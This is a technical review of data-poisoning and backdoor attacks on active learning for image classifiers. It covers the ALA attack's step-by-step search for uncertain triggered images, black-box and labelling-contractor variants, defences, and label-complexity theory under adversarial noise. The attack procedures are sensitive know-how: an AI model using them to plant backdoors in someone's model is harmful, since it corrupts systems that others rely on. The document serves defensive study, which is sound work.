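Strategies that spread queries out should resist the attack for much the same reason. Core-set selection might well pick one planted image early, because zero is far from the features of real images. The other planted images would then be too close to a labelled example to be worth querying. BADGE would pick at most about one per batch, since images with the same features have the same gradient.

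Clustering can fail to stop the attack, though, if the learner first shortlists images by uncertainty. To improve entropy sampling, Gupte and colleagues shortlist the most uncertain images, 50 for each label they will request in that round, then cluster the shortlist and query one image per cluster. This works well on clean pools. In the second round on CIFAR-100, clustering added 16.6 percentage points to the accuracy of entropy sampling. They request one label per class per round, so with ten classes the shortlist would hold 500 images. An attacker with 500 planted images could fill it completely, and all ten queries in the first round would go to planted images. In the next round, ten real images would enter the shortlist, and most of the clusters would probably form around them. With 1,000 planted images, however, the shortlist would contain only planted images until the learner had labeled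 more than 500 of them. Removing duplicates before making the shortlist would prevent this.

Random sampling is a simpler fallback. With eight real images for every planted one, it would use about 56 of 500 labels on planted images, so the team would need 12.5% more labels to get 500 real images labeled. The mixture from the previous section, which chooses three quarters of its queries at random, would lose about 160 labels if entropy sampling always chose planted images.

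Giving up plain entropy sampling may not hurt performance. In Gupte and colleagues' tests on four clean image collections, entropy sampling did worse than random sampling in every round they list from the second to the sixteenth, even with a well-chosen starting set. By round 16, on all four collections, BADGE was 0.8 to 2.2 points ahead of random sampling and core-set selection was behind it. BADGE therefore looks like the protection that gives up the least performance here, at least for small budgets and for an attacker who uses a single data point.

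An attacker who expects these defences would spread the planted images over many points. If each of 50 points held ten images, one from every class, the labels at each point would still contradict each other, but a learner that requests one label per point would waste only 50 labels. To waste 500, the attacker would need 500 separate points, and then no two images would share a point.

Scattered poison can still do harm by other means. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) chose weights that would make the head inaccurate, then altered images so that training would move the head towards those weights. Adding 1,500 of these images to the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 reduced the accuracy of a linear head on a frozen network from 93.0% to 71.5%. The attacker knew the training data. The head trained on every image, so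 the result does not show whether a query strategy would select the poisoned ones.

No published work seems to have tested duplicate detection or diversity-based selection against Müller and Böttinger's attack. They used only entropy sampling and left better defences to future work, as Zhi and colleagues did with diversity-based and hybrid strategies. Müller and Böttinger's experiments used resnet50 and YAMNet, so we don't know how well the attack would work on newer extractors. DINOv2 normalises its output, which probably prevents an attacker from producing an all-zero feature vector, so the attacker would have to aim for another point.

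## Backdoors that make the query strategy select them

Müller and Böttinger's attack makes a model inaccurate, which the team training it can notice. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model fails only on images that carry the trigger. To plant a backdoor through active learning, an attacker needs the query strategy to select images with the trigger for annotation. Zhi and colleagues designed an attack called ALA that does this by adjusting each of these images until the model's prediction is uncertain.

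### How correct labels can teach a backdoor

Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify anything with a certain pattern of stripes as a ship. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the stripes only to real pictures of ships, and the annotator correctly labels them as ships. During training the stripes always appear with the label "ship", so the model can learn to treat them as evidence of a ship. The attacker later puts the same stripes on a picture of a truck, and the model classifies it as a ship.

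A network that already recognises a ship from its hull is unlikely to learn much from the trigger stripes, so this kind of backdoor tends to need a strong trigger or pictures that are hard to recognise.

Zhi and colleagues took two triggers, SIG and CL, from earlier work. SIG lays regular light and dark stripes over the whole image. CL adds a small patch and distorts the image in a way that confuses neural networks.

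### Why the trigger alone may not be enough

ALA prepares its images in four steps.

1. The attacker runs the current model on the new images and ranks them by entropy.
2. Starting from the top, the attacker checks what each image shows and keeps those that belong to the target class, until there are enough.
3. For each image kept, the attacker makes 100 variants with added noise, blur or changes in brightness and contrast. The attacker puts the trigger on every variant and keeps the one with the highest entropy.
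4. The attacker takes the trigger off that variant and repeats step 3 with it, up to 15 times in all.

If $V(x)$ is the set of variants tried for an image $x$, and $T$ is the operation that adds the trigger, the attacker is looking for

$$\tilde x = \arg\max_{x' \in V(x)} H\big(P_\theta(\cdot\,|\,T(x'))\big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's predicted probabilities. The image that goes into the pool is $T(\tilde x)$.

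The search measures entropy with the trigger in place because adding a trigger changes the model's prediction and may make it more confident. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, without any adjustment, entropy sampling queried 2.0% of the images that carried the CL trigger, compared with 12.8% for random sampling. After 15 iterations of the search, entropy sampling queried 62.2%.

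The SIG trigger on CIFAR-10 shows a milder version of the same problem. Without adjustment, entropy sampling queried 29.1% of the marked images. That is well above chance, but the attacker had started from the 50 or so most uncertain images in a class of about 1,000, and the learner would label a tenth of the pool. Entropy sampling would probably have queried most of those images if the attacker had not marked them.

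### Forty-five poisoned images among 1,000 labels

Zhi and colleagues simulated a team adapting a deployed model to images taken under worse conditions. To create these images, they applied random corruptions, such as noise or blur, to each test image until the model misclassified it. The model therefore starts out wrong about every image in the pool that the attacker hasn't altered. The learner labels 10% of the pool over ten rounds, and the attacker has altered 0.5% or 1% of the pool. All the altered images come from one target class, and the results are averages over ten choices of that class.

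The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with the SIG trigger and 15 iterations of the search. The pool has 10,000 images, 50 of them (0.5%) poisoned, and the learner requests 1,000 labels. Attack success is the share of triggered test images that the final model assigns to the target class.

| Query strategy | Poisoned images queried | Count out of 50 | Enrichment factor | Attack success | Accuracy on clean pool images |
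|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6% | 4 | 0.9 | 16.4% | 57.8% |
| Margin | 35.5% | 18 | 3.6 | 30.0% | 57.2% |
| Entropy | 89.4% | 45 | 8.9 | 43.7% | 55.2% |
| Least confidence | 95.8% | 48 | 9.6 | 48.2% | 56.6% |

The baseline for attack success is 10%. A model without a backdoor assigns each striped image to one class, which matches exactly one of the ten target classes, so its success rate averaged over all ten targets is 10%.

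Under entropy sampling, poisoned images made up 0.5% of the pool but about 4.5% of the labeled images. The learner queried all 45 in the first round of 100 labels, so nearly half of that batch was poisoned, and the attack already succeeded 41% of the time after that round. The other 900 labels went almost entirely to clean images, but training on them did not remove the backdoor.

The first few poisoned images account for most of the attack's success. Without the search, entropy sampling queried about 15 of them, and the attack's success rate was 29.7%. Tripling that number to 45 added only 14 percentage points. Doubling the share of poisoned images in the pool to 1% raised the number queried to about 74 and the success rate to 48.1%. A defence that removes half of the poisoned images will therefore reduce attack success by much less than half.

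Judging by the last column, protection would have sacrificed very little accuracy here. With the same number of labels, random sampling produced the most accurate model of the four and the weakest backdoor. On Fashion-MNIST, however, with the same trigger and amount of poison, entropy sampling was about two points more accurate than random sampling.

Margin sampling did better than the other two uncertainty rules, probably because the search maximised entropy. An image can have high entropy without a close tie between its top two classes, as with A and B in the first section. A team shouldn't rely on this advantage, since an attacker who expects margin sampling can run the same search to make the margin small.

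### Where the 94% comes from

The highest success rate in the study's abstract, 94%, comes from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, with the SIG trigger and 1% poison. Random sampling gave 84.4% in the same setting. The SVHN pool consists of about 26,000 test images, so roughly 29 poisoned images among 2,600 random labels were enough to reach that rate. ALA's search for uncertain images added about ten percentage points to an attack that would have worked anyway, and a team with this kind of data could not protect itself by switching to random sampling.

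ALA made a larger difference on SVHN with 0.5% poison, where entropy sampling gave 93.0% and random sampling 64.6%. The 43% improvement over random selection claimed in the introduction is probably a relative figure, because no comparison on the same data shows a gap of 43 percentage points.

The CL trigger mostly failed. On SVHN, its success rate never rose above the 10% floor, even when Zhi and colleagues forced every poisoned image into the first batch. On CIFAR-10 with 0.5% poison, entropy sampling queried 81% of the CL images, yet the attack succeeded only 25% of the time. Forcing them all in raised the success rate to 55%. The gap is too large to come only from the missing fifth of the images. One possible explanation is that the noise and blur that make the model uncertain about an image also make this trigger harder to learn.

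Success rates also vary widely between target classes. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by SIG, more than half of the classes had success rates above 50% and some were above 70%, so an attacker who can choose the target may do better than the average. Some mistakes in the study make its details less reliable. For example, its selection rates for SVHN at 0.5% poison are identical for both triggers in every cell, so at least one set is almost certainly a copying error.

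### What the attacker has to know about the model

Zhi and colleagues give their attacker white-box access to the current model. They also tried the poisoned images on models with a different architecture, or with the same architecture trained from a different random start. The selection rate and attack success both fell to about the level of random sampling. Standard methods for making attacks transfer, such as optimising against several models at once, did not help. Their explanation is that models of similar accuracy are unsure about different images. The study gives no figures for this result, although it is the most useful one for a defender.

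The search itself uses only the model's output probabilities, so an attacker without full access could, in principle, run it with the SIG trigger by submitting images to the deployed model and reading those probabilities. Zhi and colleagues did not try this. Preparing 50 images, with 100 variants of each per iteration for 15 iterations, would take about 75,000 submissions, and ranking the pool first would take another 10,000.

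An earlier attack worked this way. Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021), in *Double-Cross Attacks*, trained a second network to produce one faint trigger that also makes the victim model unsure. The attacker submits up to about 520,000 images to the victim. In the stricter version, the attacker sees only the predicted class, and so treats a wrong prediction as a sign that the model is probably unsure. On CIFAR-10 this version succeeded 68% of the time on average, with the trigger 50% stronger at test time than in the training images. Keeping a model's parameters secret is therefore weak protection if anyone can query it, although limiting the number of queries would make the attack harder.

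ALA also assumes that the attacker can rank the whole pool and then choose which images to alter. An outsider who only contributes images could get a similar effect by starting from a large private collection. With ten equally common classes, the outsider would have to check about 500 images, half as many as the defender will label, to find 50 of the target class.

### Whether annotators would notice

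Zhi and colleagues describe the poisoned images as undetectable to human annotators, but no annotator looked at them. They took every label in their experiments from the original data sets.

The changes are large enough to make the claim doubtful. SIG raises and lowers brightness by up to 50 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the lightest and darkest stripes can differ by 100, about two fifths of the range. The pattern repeats six times across an image 32 pixels wide. A person would very likely see this, though in a pool full of noisy and blurred pictures they might mistake it for another kind of damage.

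A clean-label attack may work even if people notice the trigger, because the attacker only needs them to give the correct label, and a striped ship is still easy to recognise as a ship. In 2020, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested this with workers hired through Amazon's labelling service. The workers gave the label the attacker wanted for 98.1% of the images with a trigger, and the correct label for 99.1% of the clean ones. They could answer "unsure", but had not been told to look for tampering. The images were detailed photographs with a different trigger, so the test is weak evidence of whether people would notice SIG's stripes. It does suggest that annotators who are asked only for a class will usually label an image even if it has a trigger.

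### Poisoning before and after selection

An attacker who can poison data after the learner has chosen it does not need to get past the query strategy. *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning* (Mendez, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared poisoning before and after selection. Mendez trained two identical small networks by uncertainty sampling, with 1,500 queries in each of 15 rounds. She marked a random 1% or 5% of the whole pool for one network, and the same percentage of each queried batch for the other. Unlike ALA, the attack did not adjust the images to make the network uncertain about them, and it seems to have changed their labels.

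Poisoning after selection was stronger and steadier on all three of Mendez's image collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign). On MNIST with one of the triggers, it reached about 100% success, while poisoning before selection varied between about 60% and 100% from round to round. According to Mendez, this is because the learner trains on every image marked after selection but may never query one marked before it. The labelled set eventually grew to 22,500 images, almost half of the pool on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The gap would probably be wider if only 10% of the pool were labelled.

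No query strategy can stop an attacker who acts after selection, such as a dishonest labelling contractor. A team might stop one without any extra labels by keeping its own copies of the images it sends out, then either comparing them with the ones that come back or training on its own copies.

Clean labels also limit how many images this attacker can poison. In a separate experiment, Mendez let only queried images of the target class carry the trigger, up to 2% or 5% of each 1,500-image batch (30 or 75 images). GTSRB has 43 classes, so a batch holds about 35 images of an average class, too few to reach the 5% limit, and even fewer of an infrequent one. Mendez found that the attack was often weak on GTSRB for this reason. It did well on CIFAR-10, where ten classes of equal size provided plenty of images to mark.

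A class can also come to be queried rarely even if it isn't rare in the pool. On MNIST, a deeper network queried fewer and fewer images of the target class as training went on, presumably because it had already learned to recognise them. Mendez suggests that an attacker would benefit if the queries were spread more evenly across classes. A team that changes its query strategy to label more of a rare class would spread them more evenly, and would give this attacker more images to mark.

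ALA's attacker has less of this problem because the query strategy selects the adjusted images. But the attacker still has to find images to adjust, and collecting 50 from a class that makes up 1/43 of the pool means checking about 2,150.

### The proposed defences

Zhi and colleagues suggest three kinds of defence: training the model to be less overconfident, looking for anomalies among the queried images, and randomising or combining query strategies. They test none of these, and as of October 2026 nobody else seems to have published a test of any of them against ALA.

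Training against overconfidence looks the least promising. It would change the model's probabilities, but the attacker in this study has the model and can run the search again on the new one.

Combining query strategies will not help much if they all use the same model's predictions. Entropy and least confidence selected 45 and 48 of the 50 poisoned images, so alternating between them would hardly change the outcome. Mixing in random queries, as in the defence against boundary points, would reduce the number of poisoned images selected, but about 15 are enough for an attack success rate near 30%.

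Ranking the pool with a second, private model may work better than combining rules. A team could train this model on the same original data from a different random start. If Zhi and colleagues' transfer result holds, it would query about five of the 50 poisoned images, as random sampling does. The team would need another training run but no more labels. This would not be enough on SVHN, where the backdoor worked even under random sampling.

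Anomaly detection conflicts with active learning, as both Mendez and Sanchez Vicarte et al. describe. Active learning selects unusual examples because the model can learn something new from them, but an anomaly filter removes these examples too. The conflict is especially strong in ALA's setting, where every image in the pool is corrupted in some way.

Checking a whole batch at once avoids part of this conflict. Under entropy sampling, the first 100 queries on CIFAR-10 contained about 45 poisoned images, all from one class. If the other 55 were spread evenly over the ten classes, the target class would have about 50 images instead of the expected ten. The stripes are the same in every poisoned image, so averaging the images of that class would tend to blur the ships and leave the stripes. The team would still have to pay for the 45 labels, 4.5% of its budget, before it could discard them.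 Mendez also recommends concentrating checks on the early rounds, because attack success in her experiments rose fastest then.

Two established detection methods that she suggests, spectral signatures and activation clustering, look for an odd group among the examples of one class. They usually assume the odd group is a minority. In ALA's first batch, that group would make up about nine tenths of the target class, so the team would have to include older, trusted images of that class in the comparison.

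Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested one defence against their own attack, a form of training that makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its input. On CIFAR-10, attack success fell from over 60% to between 15% and 23%, and accuracy on normal images fell from 95% to 90%. The defence may help less against ALA, because ALA's stripes are a much larger change than this training is meant to resist.

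An attacker who expects someone to check the batch can plant fewer images. Uncertainty sampling often selects more images from one difficult class, so fifteen extra ships among the first 100 queries would be much harder to recognise as an attack.

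## How many extra labels an adversary can force a learner to buy

The last three sections described particular attacks on particular learners. Learning theorists instead try to prove how many labels a learner needs against any attacker of a given strength, a number they call the label complexity. Most of the proofs concern much simpler classifiers than image networks, and they usually show how fast the number grows rather than its exact value.

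### How one wrong label defeats binary search

Suppose every example is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally common. Examples above an unknown threshold are positive and those below it are negative. A learner that puts the threshold within $\varepsilon$ of the right place has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$.

To find the threshold by binary search, the learner queries the example in the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the threshold, and repeats. Each label halves the interval, so reaching an error rate of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ labels, or ten when $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. A passive learner, which labels examples drawn at random, needs about $1/\varepsilon$ labels, or 1,000, because the gaps between its examples have to shrink to about $\varepsilon$.

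Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006) point out in *Agnostic Active Learning* that binary search is fragile. Suppose the true threshold is 0.3 and the annotator wrongly labels the first query, at 0.5, as negative. The learner discards everything below 0.5, including the threshold. Every later label is correct and positive, so the search converges to 0.5 and ends with 20% error. More labels cannot help, because the learner never queries below 0.5 again. A wrong answer to query number $k$ can add up to $2^{-k}$ to the error rate, so an attacker does best to corrupt the earliest queries. A passive learner with 1,000 labels would misclassify that one point at 0.5 and keep its threshold near 0.3.

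If the learner queries three neighbouring examples at each step and takes the majority label, it needs 30 labels instead of ten, and a single wrong label at any step does no harm. This does not protect it from an attacker who can mislabel 1% of the examples. The attacker can mislabel everything between 0.495 and 0.505, and in a large pool all three neighbours queried near 0.5 would fall in that range. The learner has to spread its queries over a wider region, and must not discard half the line based on only a few labels.

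### Wrong labels and planted examples

*The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and Long, 2013) uses two standard models of the attacker. In one, adversarial label noise, the attacker does not change the examples but may choose which ones get wrong labels, up to a fraction $\eta$ of the data, before the learner sees any examples.

Under malicious noise, the attacker also chooses inputs. Each time the learner draws an example, it gets a real one with its correct label with probability $1-\eta$. With probability $\eta$ it gets any example the attacker chooses, and that choice may depend on everything the learner has done so far. Awasthi and colleagues adapt this to active learning by showing the learner only the input and counting a label only when the learner requests it. Unlike the clean-label attackers of the earlier sections, this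 one also controls the labels of the planted examples.

In 1988 Kearns and Li proved that no learner can reliably reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$ if the rate of malicious noise exceeds

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose two classifiers disagree on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of real inputs, and one of them is correct. The learner sees a real example from the disputed region with probability $(1-\eta)\varepsilon$, and its label supports the correct classifier. With probability $\eta$, the attacker plants a similar input with the opposite label. If the two probabilities are equal, the learner sees as much evidence for one classifier as for the other, and buying more labels will not show which is correct.

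Under malicious noise, an attacker can prevent a learner from guaranteeing an error rate of $\varepsilon$ once the ratio of planted to real examples reaches $\varepsilon$. After 15 rounds of the boundary attack that David Miller and colleagues tested, the ratio was 15 to 190, or 7.9%, so no theorem of this kind could guarantee an error rate below 7.9%. On the Gaussian data, their learner recovered with the help of correct labels, which the malicious-noise model does not guarantee.

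### Discarding a classifier only on strong evidence

Balcan and colleagues designed $A^2$ (short for "agnostic active"), an algorithm that tolerates wrong labels whatever their source. It is a form of disagreement-based learning, in which the learner keeps a set of candidate classifiers and queries only examples on which they disagree.

1. The learner starts with every classifier of some type, such as every threshold on the line.
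2. It finds the region of disagreement, which contains every input that at least two of the remaining classifiers label differently.
3. It draws examples at random from this region and buys their labels.
4. For each classifier, it computes a range that very probably contains the classifier's true error rate in the region. It discards a classifier only if the bottom of its range lies above the top of some other classifier's range.
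5. When the region has shrunk by half, the learner begins a new round with fresh labels. It stops when the best remaining classifiers can differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in overall error.

In the threshold example, one wrong label at 0.5 would shift all these ranges slightly but not rule out 0.3. The random draws in step 3 also weaken the boundary attack described earlier, because the learner is no more likely to draw a planted point on the boundary than any other example in the region.

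The number of labels depends on $\nu$, the error rate of the best available classifier when the wrong labels count as errors. The learner aims for an error rate of at most $\nu+\varepsilon$. As long as the region is much larger than $\nu$, wrong labels make up a small part of it, and a modest number of labels is enough to halve it. This stops working when the region has shrunk to about $\nu$, because wrong labels can then fill a large part of it. From there the learner has to compare error rates inside the region to an accuracy of about $\varepsilon/\nu$. Measuring a proportion to accuracy $a$ takes on the order of $1/a^2$ labels, so the cost is of order

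$$\frac{\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

No algorithm can avoid this term in general. Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that on some data every active learner must make about $\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ queries. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, raised the bound to $d\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that classifiers of a given type can label in every possible way (1 for thresholds). The corresponding bound for passive learning is $d\nu/\varepsilon^2$.

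The table uses $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $d=1$ and omits constants and logarithmic factors. The active learner also needs about seven labels for the search.

| Error of best classifier, $\nu$ | Active learning, $\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ | Passive learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 25 | 500 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 625 | 2,500 |

With $\nu=0.10$, active learning needs a tenth of the labels that passive learning needs. With $\nu=\varepsilon=0.01$, the noise term is a single label, the seven search labels dominate, and active learning keeps nearly all of its advantage over the 100 labels of passive learning. (This case sits at the edge of the theorems. Balcan and colleagues prove the full logarithmic saving only for $\nu$ below $\varepsilon/16$, and the lower bound of Beygelzimer and colleagues needs $\nu$ to be at least $2\varepsilon$.)

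An attacker who raises $\nu$ from 0.01 to 0.10 therefore makes the active learner buy about 100 extra labels and the passive learner about 900. The active learner still needs fewer labels in total, but doubling $\nu$ quadruples the number it needs and only doubles the number the passive learner needs. Active learning loses its advantage entirely as $\nu$ approaches one half.

### How literally to take these numbers

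To prove the lower bound, Beygelzimer and colleagues put most of the data on one easy point and spread the rest over $d-1$ hard points whose labels are nearly coin flips. With $\nu=0.10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the easy point gets 76% of the data, and each hard point has its more common label only 58% of the time. An active learner can save labels by skipping the easy point, but it still needs many queries at each hard point to find out which label is more common. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) proves that a classifier that may abstain on such near-coin-flip examples needs exponentially fewer labels.

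The constants are very loose. In the same case, the proof guarantees only about 1.15 queries per hard point, while the formula gives 100. For the upper bound, the standard passive bound that Balcan and colleagues use requires about 12 million labels to learn one threshold to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. $A^2$ provably never needs much more than twice the passive figure, which is reassuring about the order of growth but useless for planning a budget. *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* (2021) notes that practitioners often replace these bounds with a hand-tuned constant, which is hard to set before a lot of data has come in.

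For classifiers with many inputs, the older guarantees are also weaker than the table suggests. Balcan and colleagues showed that $A^2$ keeps its logarithmic saving for flat boundaries through the centre of a sphere, with data spread evenly over the surface, if $\nu<\varepsilon/(16\sqrt d)$. With 784 inputs, as for the digit images earlier, and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this allows about one wrong label in 45,000. The $\sqrt d$ appears because a small set of similar classifiers can still disagree over a large region when they can differ in many directions. The disagreement coefficient measures this effect, and for two decades it appeared in the main term of the general bounds. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removed the coefficient from that term. The main term is now below the passive one by a factor proportional to $\nu$, so the tenfold saving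 at $\nu=0.10$ applies to every type of classifier.

### Weighting each label by the chance of buying it

$A^2$ has to keep track of every surviving classifier, which is rarely feasible. Importance-weighted active learning, the method that Beygelzimer and colleagues introduced in 2008, deals with selection bias more directly. The learner sees examples one at a time and buys the label of example $x_t$ with probability $p_t$. If it buys the label, it gives the example a weight of $1/p_t$ in training. After $T$ examples, its estimate of a classifier $h$'s average loss is

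$$L_T(h)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Q_t}{p_t}\,\ell(h(x_t),y_t),$$

where $Q_t$ is 1 if the learner bought the label and 0 otherwise, and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. Each example enters the sum with probability $p_t$ and weight $1/p_t$, so on average it counts exactly once, as it would if the learner had labelled everything.

Weighting each label by the inverse of its selection probability also cancels the over-selection of poison. In the first section's example, a learner queried 60 of 100 poisoned examples and 940 of 9,900 clean ones. If it had chosen them at random with those probabilities, 0.6 and about 0.095, each poisoned example would get a weight of 1.67 and each clean one a weight of 10.5. The poison's total weight would be 100 out of 10,000, or 1%, the same as its share of the pool. The learner would still have used 60 labels on poison, and the remaining 1% could still do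 harm, as it did in the backdoor experiments where random sampling gave no protection.

The correction works only if every example has some chance of being queried. Ordinary entropy sampling gives most of the pool zero probability, and weighting can't make up for examples the learner never queries. Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore consider a minimum probability $p_{\min}$, which plays much the same role as the random queries in the mixed strategies tested against boundary points.

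A low minimum query probability saves labels but makes the loss estimates noisy. If a classifier gets an example wrong and the learner queries that example with probability $p$, the example adds $1/p$ to the classifier's loss when queried and nothing otherwise. The average is 1, but the variance is $1/p-1$, which is 9 at $p=0.1$ and 99 at $p=0.01$. A mislabelled example that the learner queries at $p=0.1$ counts as ten mislabelled examples, so an attacker could occasionally benefit by chance. The learner needs up to $2/p_{\min}^2$ times as many labels as a passive learner, which is 8 times as many for a minimum of 0.5 and 200 times as many for a minimum of 0.1.

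Results in practice were much better than the worst case. Beygelzimer and colleagues tested a version with a minimum probability of 0.1 on five standard data sets, using the disagreement among ten decision trees to set the probabilities. It bought between 40% and 82% of the labels. Its error rate ranged from 3.1 percentage points lower to 0.8 points higher than that of a learner that bought all of them. None of these tests included an attacker, so they show that the safeguard has little downside but don't measure how much protection it gives.

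### Linear separators under malicious noise

The results so far do not cover an attacker who plants inputs and reacts to the learner. $A^2$ assumes that examples come independently from one fixed source, so an attacker can contribute a constant stream of poisoned examples but cannot study the current model before choosing the next one. Awasthi and colleagues were the first to prove that active learning can beat passive learning against an attacker who adapts to the model.

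They assume that a flat boundary through the origin separates the real examples perfectly and that these examples follow an isotropic log-concave distribution. "Isotropic" means that the data have mean zero and equal spread in every direction. "Log-concave" means that the logarithm of the density is concave, which gives the data a single peak and thin tails. The normal distribution qualifies if its variables are standardised and uncorrelated.

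Their algorithm works in about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds. In each round, the learner collects unlabelled examples from a band around its current boundary, where $|w\cdot x|\le b$. It reduces the weight of suspicious examples, draws a random sample according to the weights and buys labels for the sample. Then it looks for a better boundary close to the old one, by minimising the hinge loss

$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{y\,(w\cdot x)}{\tau}\right),$$

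where $y$ is the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and $\tau$ shrinks along with the band. In the next round the band is narrower by a constant factor.

The width of the band limits how many queries the attacker can capture. A band of width $b$ contains a share of the real data roughly proportional to $b$, so even if every planted example falls inside it, planted examples make up only about $\eta/b$ of the band. The band never gets much narrower than $\varepsilon$. With $\eta=0.001$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, planted examples are therefore at most about a tenth of what the learner samples from, up to a constant factor. Uncertainty sampling is equivalent to using a band of zero width, which is why the boundary attack could capture every query.

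A few planted examples could still do a lot of damage under the hinge loss, which keeps growing with distance on the wrong side of the boundary. An attacker could place a mislabelled example inside the band but extremely far from the origin, and a slight turn of the boundary would then change the loss on that example more than the total loss on all the real examples. The weighting step deals with this by finding weights between 0 and 1 that keep nearly all of the data but limit the spread of the examples in every direction close to $w$. The learner does this before it buys any labels, so the step uses computing time and unlabelled data but none of the label budget.

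The algorithm reaches an error rate of $\varepsilon$ whenever the malicious noise rate is below $C\varepsilon$, for some constant $C$ that the theorem does not specify. Under this condition, the number of labels it needs still depends logarithmically on $1/\varepsilon$, whatever the attacker does. No algorithm can tolerate a noise rate above $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, however many labels it uses, so the result is the best possible apart from the constant. Earlier efficient algorithms tolerated only about $\varepsilon^3$ on such data, reduced further by a logarithmic factor.

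The number of labels also depends on the number of inputs $d$. The original bound grows roughly as $d^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$, while passive learning without noise needs about $d/\varepsilon$. For 784 inputs and $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants, that is 2.8 million labels for active learning and 78,400 for passive learning. The active guarantee is better only when $\varepsilon$ falls below about 0.00014. Awasthi and colleagues credit Steve Hanneke with pointing out that a more careful analysis of their algorithm for label noise reduces $d^2$ to $d$, which would bring the 2.8 million down to about 3,600.

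For malicious noise, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *Attribute-Efficient Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, proved a bound linear in the dimension, apart from logarithmic factors. If only $s$ of the $d$ inputs affect the label, their learner needs on the order of $s\log^4(d/\varepsilon)$ labels and tolerates the same order of noise. This is close to optimal in theory, since even without noise a learner needs about $s(\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log(d/s))$. With the numbers above, however, $\log^4(d/\varepsilon)$ is about 16,000, so when every input matters the bound is higher than with the factor of 784 that this replaces. Later papers in this line include *On the Power of Localized Perceptron for Label-Optimal Learning of Halfspaces* (2020), on wrong labels, and *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021).

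The requirement that the boundary pass through the origin looks like a technicality, but the label savings depend on it. Diakonikolas (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, proved that for boundaries in any position and normally distributed data, a learner needs about $d/(\varepsilon\log m)$ labels, where $m$ is the size of the pool. Enlarging the pool from a thousand to a million examples only halves this number, and a real improvement on passive learning takes a pool that grows exponentially with a power of $d$. A boundary far from the origin leaves very few examples on one side, and the learner first has to find one of them. (The same difficulty affects threshold search on image collections with very unequal classes.)

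### Which assumptions fail for deep networks

Disagreement-based learning relies on labels to rule out classifiers. A large network can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred images, so after 500 labels the surviving networks would still disagree about nearly everything else in the pool. The region of disagreement would hardly shrink, so $A^2$ would in effect sample at random. It would also be impossible to run, because the learner cannot list all the remaining networks. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) removed the need to maintain such a list, but its guarantee still depends on having enough labels for the flexibility of the classifier, and a small budget does not provide enough for a large network.

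Importance weights may have little effect on how a network trains, though they are easy to add to its loss. A network that fits every training example almost perfectly has a loss near zero on each one, whatever its weight. The weighted estimate of average loss is still unbiased for a classifier fixed in advance, so the weights are probably more useful for measuring a network's accuracy than for training it.

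A linear head on a frozen network comes closest to the setting of Awasthi and colleagues, because the head's boundary is flat. A team could also centre and rescale the features to make them isotropic, but making them log-concave would be hard. Features from a good extractor form a separate cluster for each class, and a log-concave density has only one peak.

A team that uses the algorithm regardless is vulnerable to Müller and Böttinger's attack. A planted image with all-zero features lies inside every band and adds nothing to the spread of the data, so the weighting step leaves its weight unchanged and the learner buys a useless label. With one planted image for every eight real ones, as on STL10, planted images would make up about 70% of a band that contains 5% of the real images.

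None of these guarantees covers backdoors. Each theorem limits the error rate on inputs from the same source as the real examples, and that source almost never produces inputs with the attacker's trigger. A model could therefore meet all of these bounds and still misclassify every image with the trigger.

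## Choosing labels to train models that resist adversarial examples

The defender has to train the model to resist inputs altered at test time, because checking the pool for planted examples does not help against such inputs. This training uses the examples that the query strategy chose. Most query strategies are designed for clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered inputs), and the examples they choose can be poor choices for improving robust accuracy (accuracy on adversarial examples).

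### Training on the worst version of each example

Adversarial training replaces each training example with the altered version on which the model does worst. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, treat it as a minimisation over a worst case:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \text{loss}(\theta, x', y)\right].$$

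The inner maximum represents the attacker, who can choose any $x'$ in which no input value differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$. For small colour photographs, researchers often set $\varepsilon$ to 8/255, so the attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The outer minimum represents the defender, who adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss on these altered examples.

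No formula gives the worst $x'$ for a neural network. Training usually approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

$$x' \leftarrow \Pi\left[x' + \eta\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_{x'}\,\text{loss}(\theta,x',y)\right)\right].$$

Each step moves every input value by $\eta$ in the direction that increases the loss, and $\Pi$ brings back any value that has gone past the limit. With ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. It needs no extra labels, because the altered example keeps its original label.

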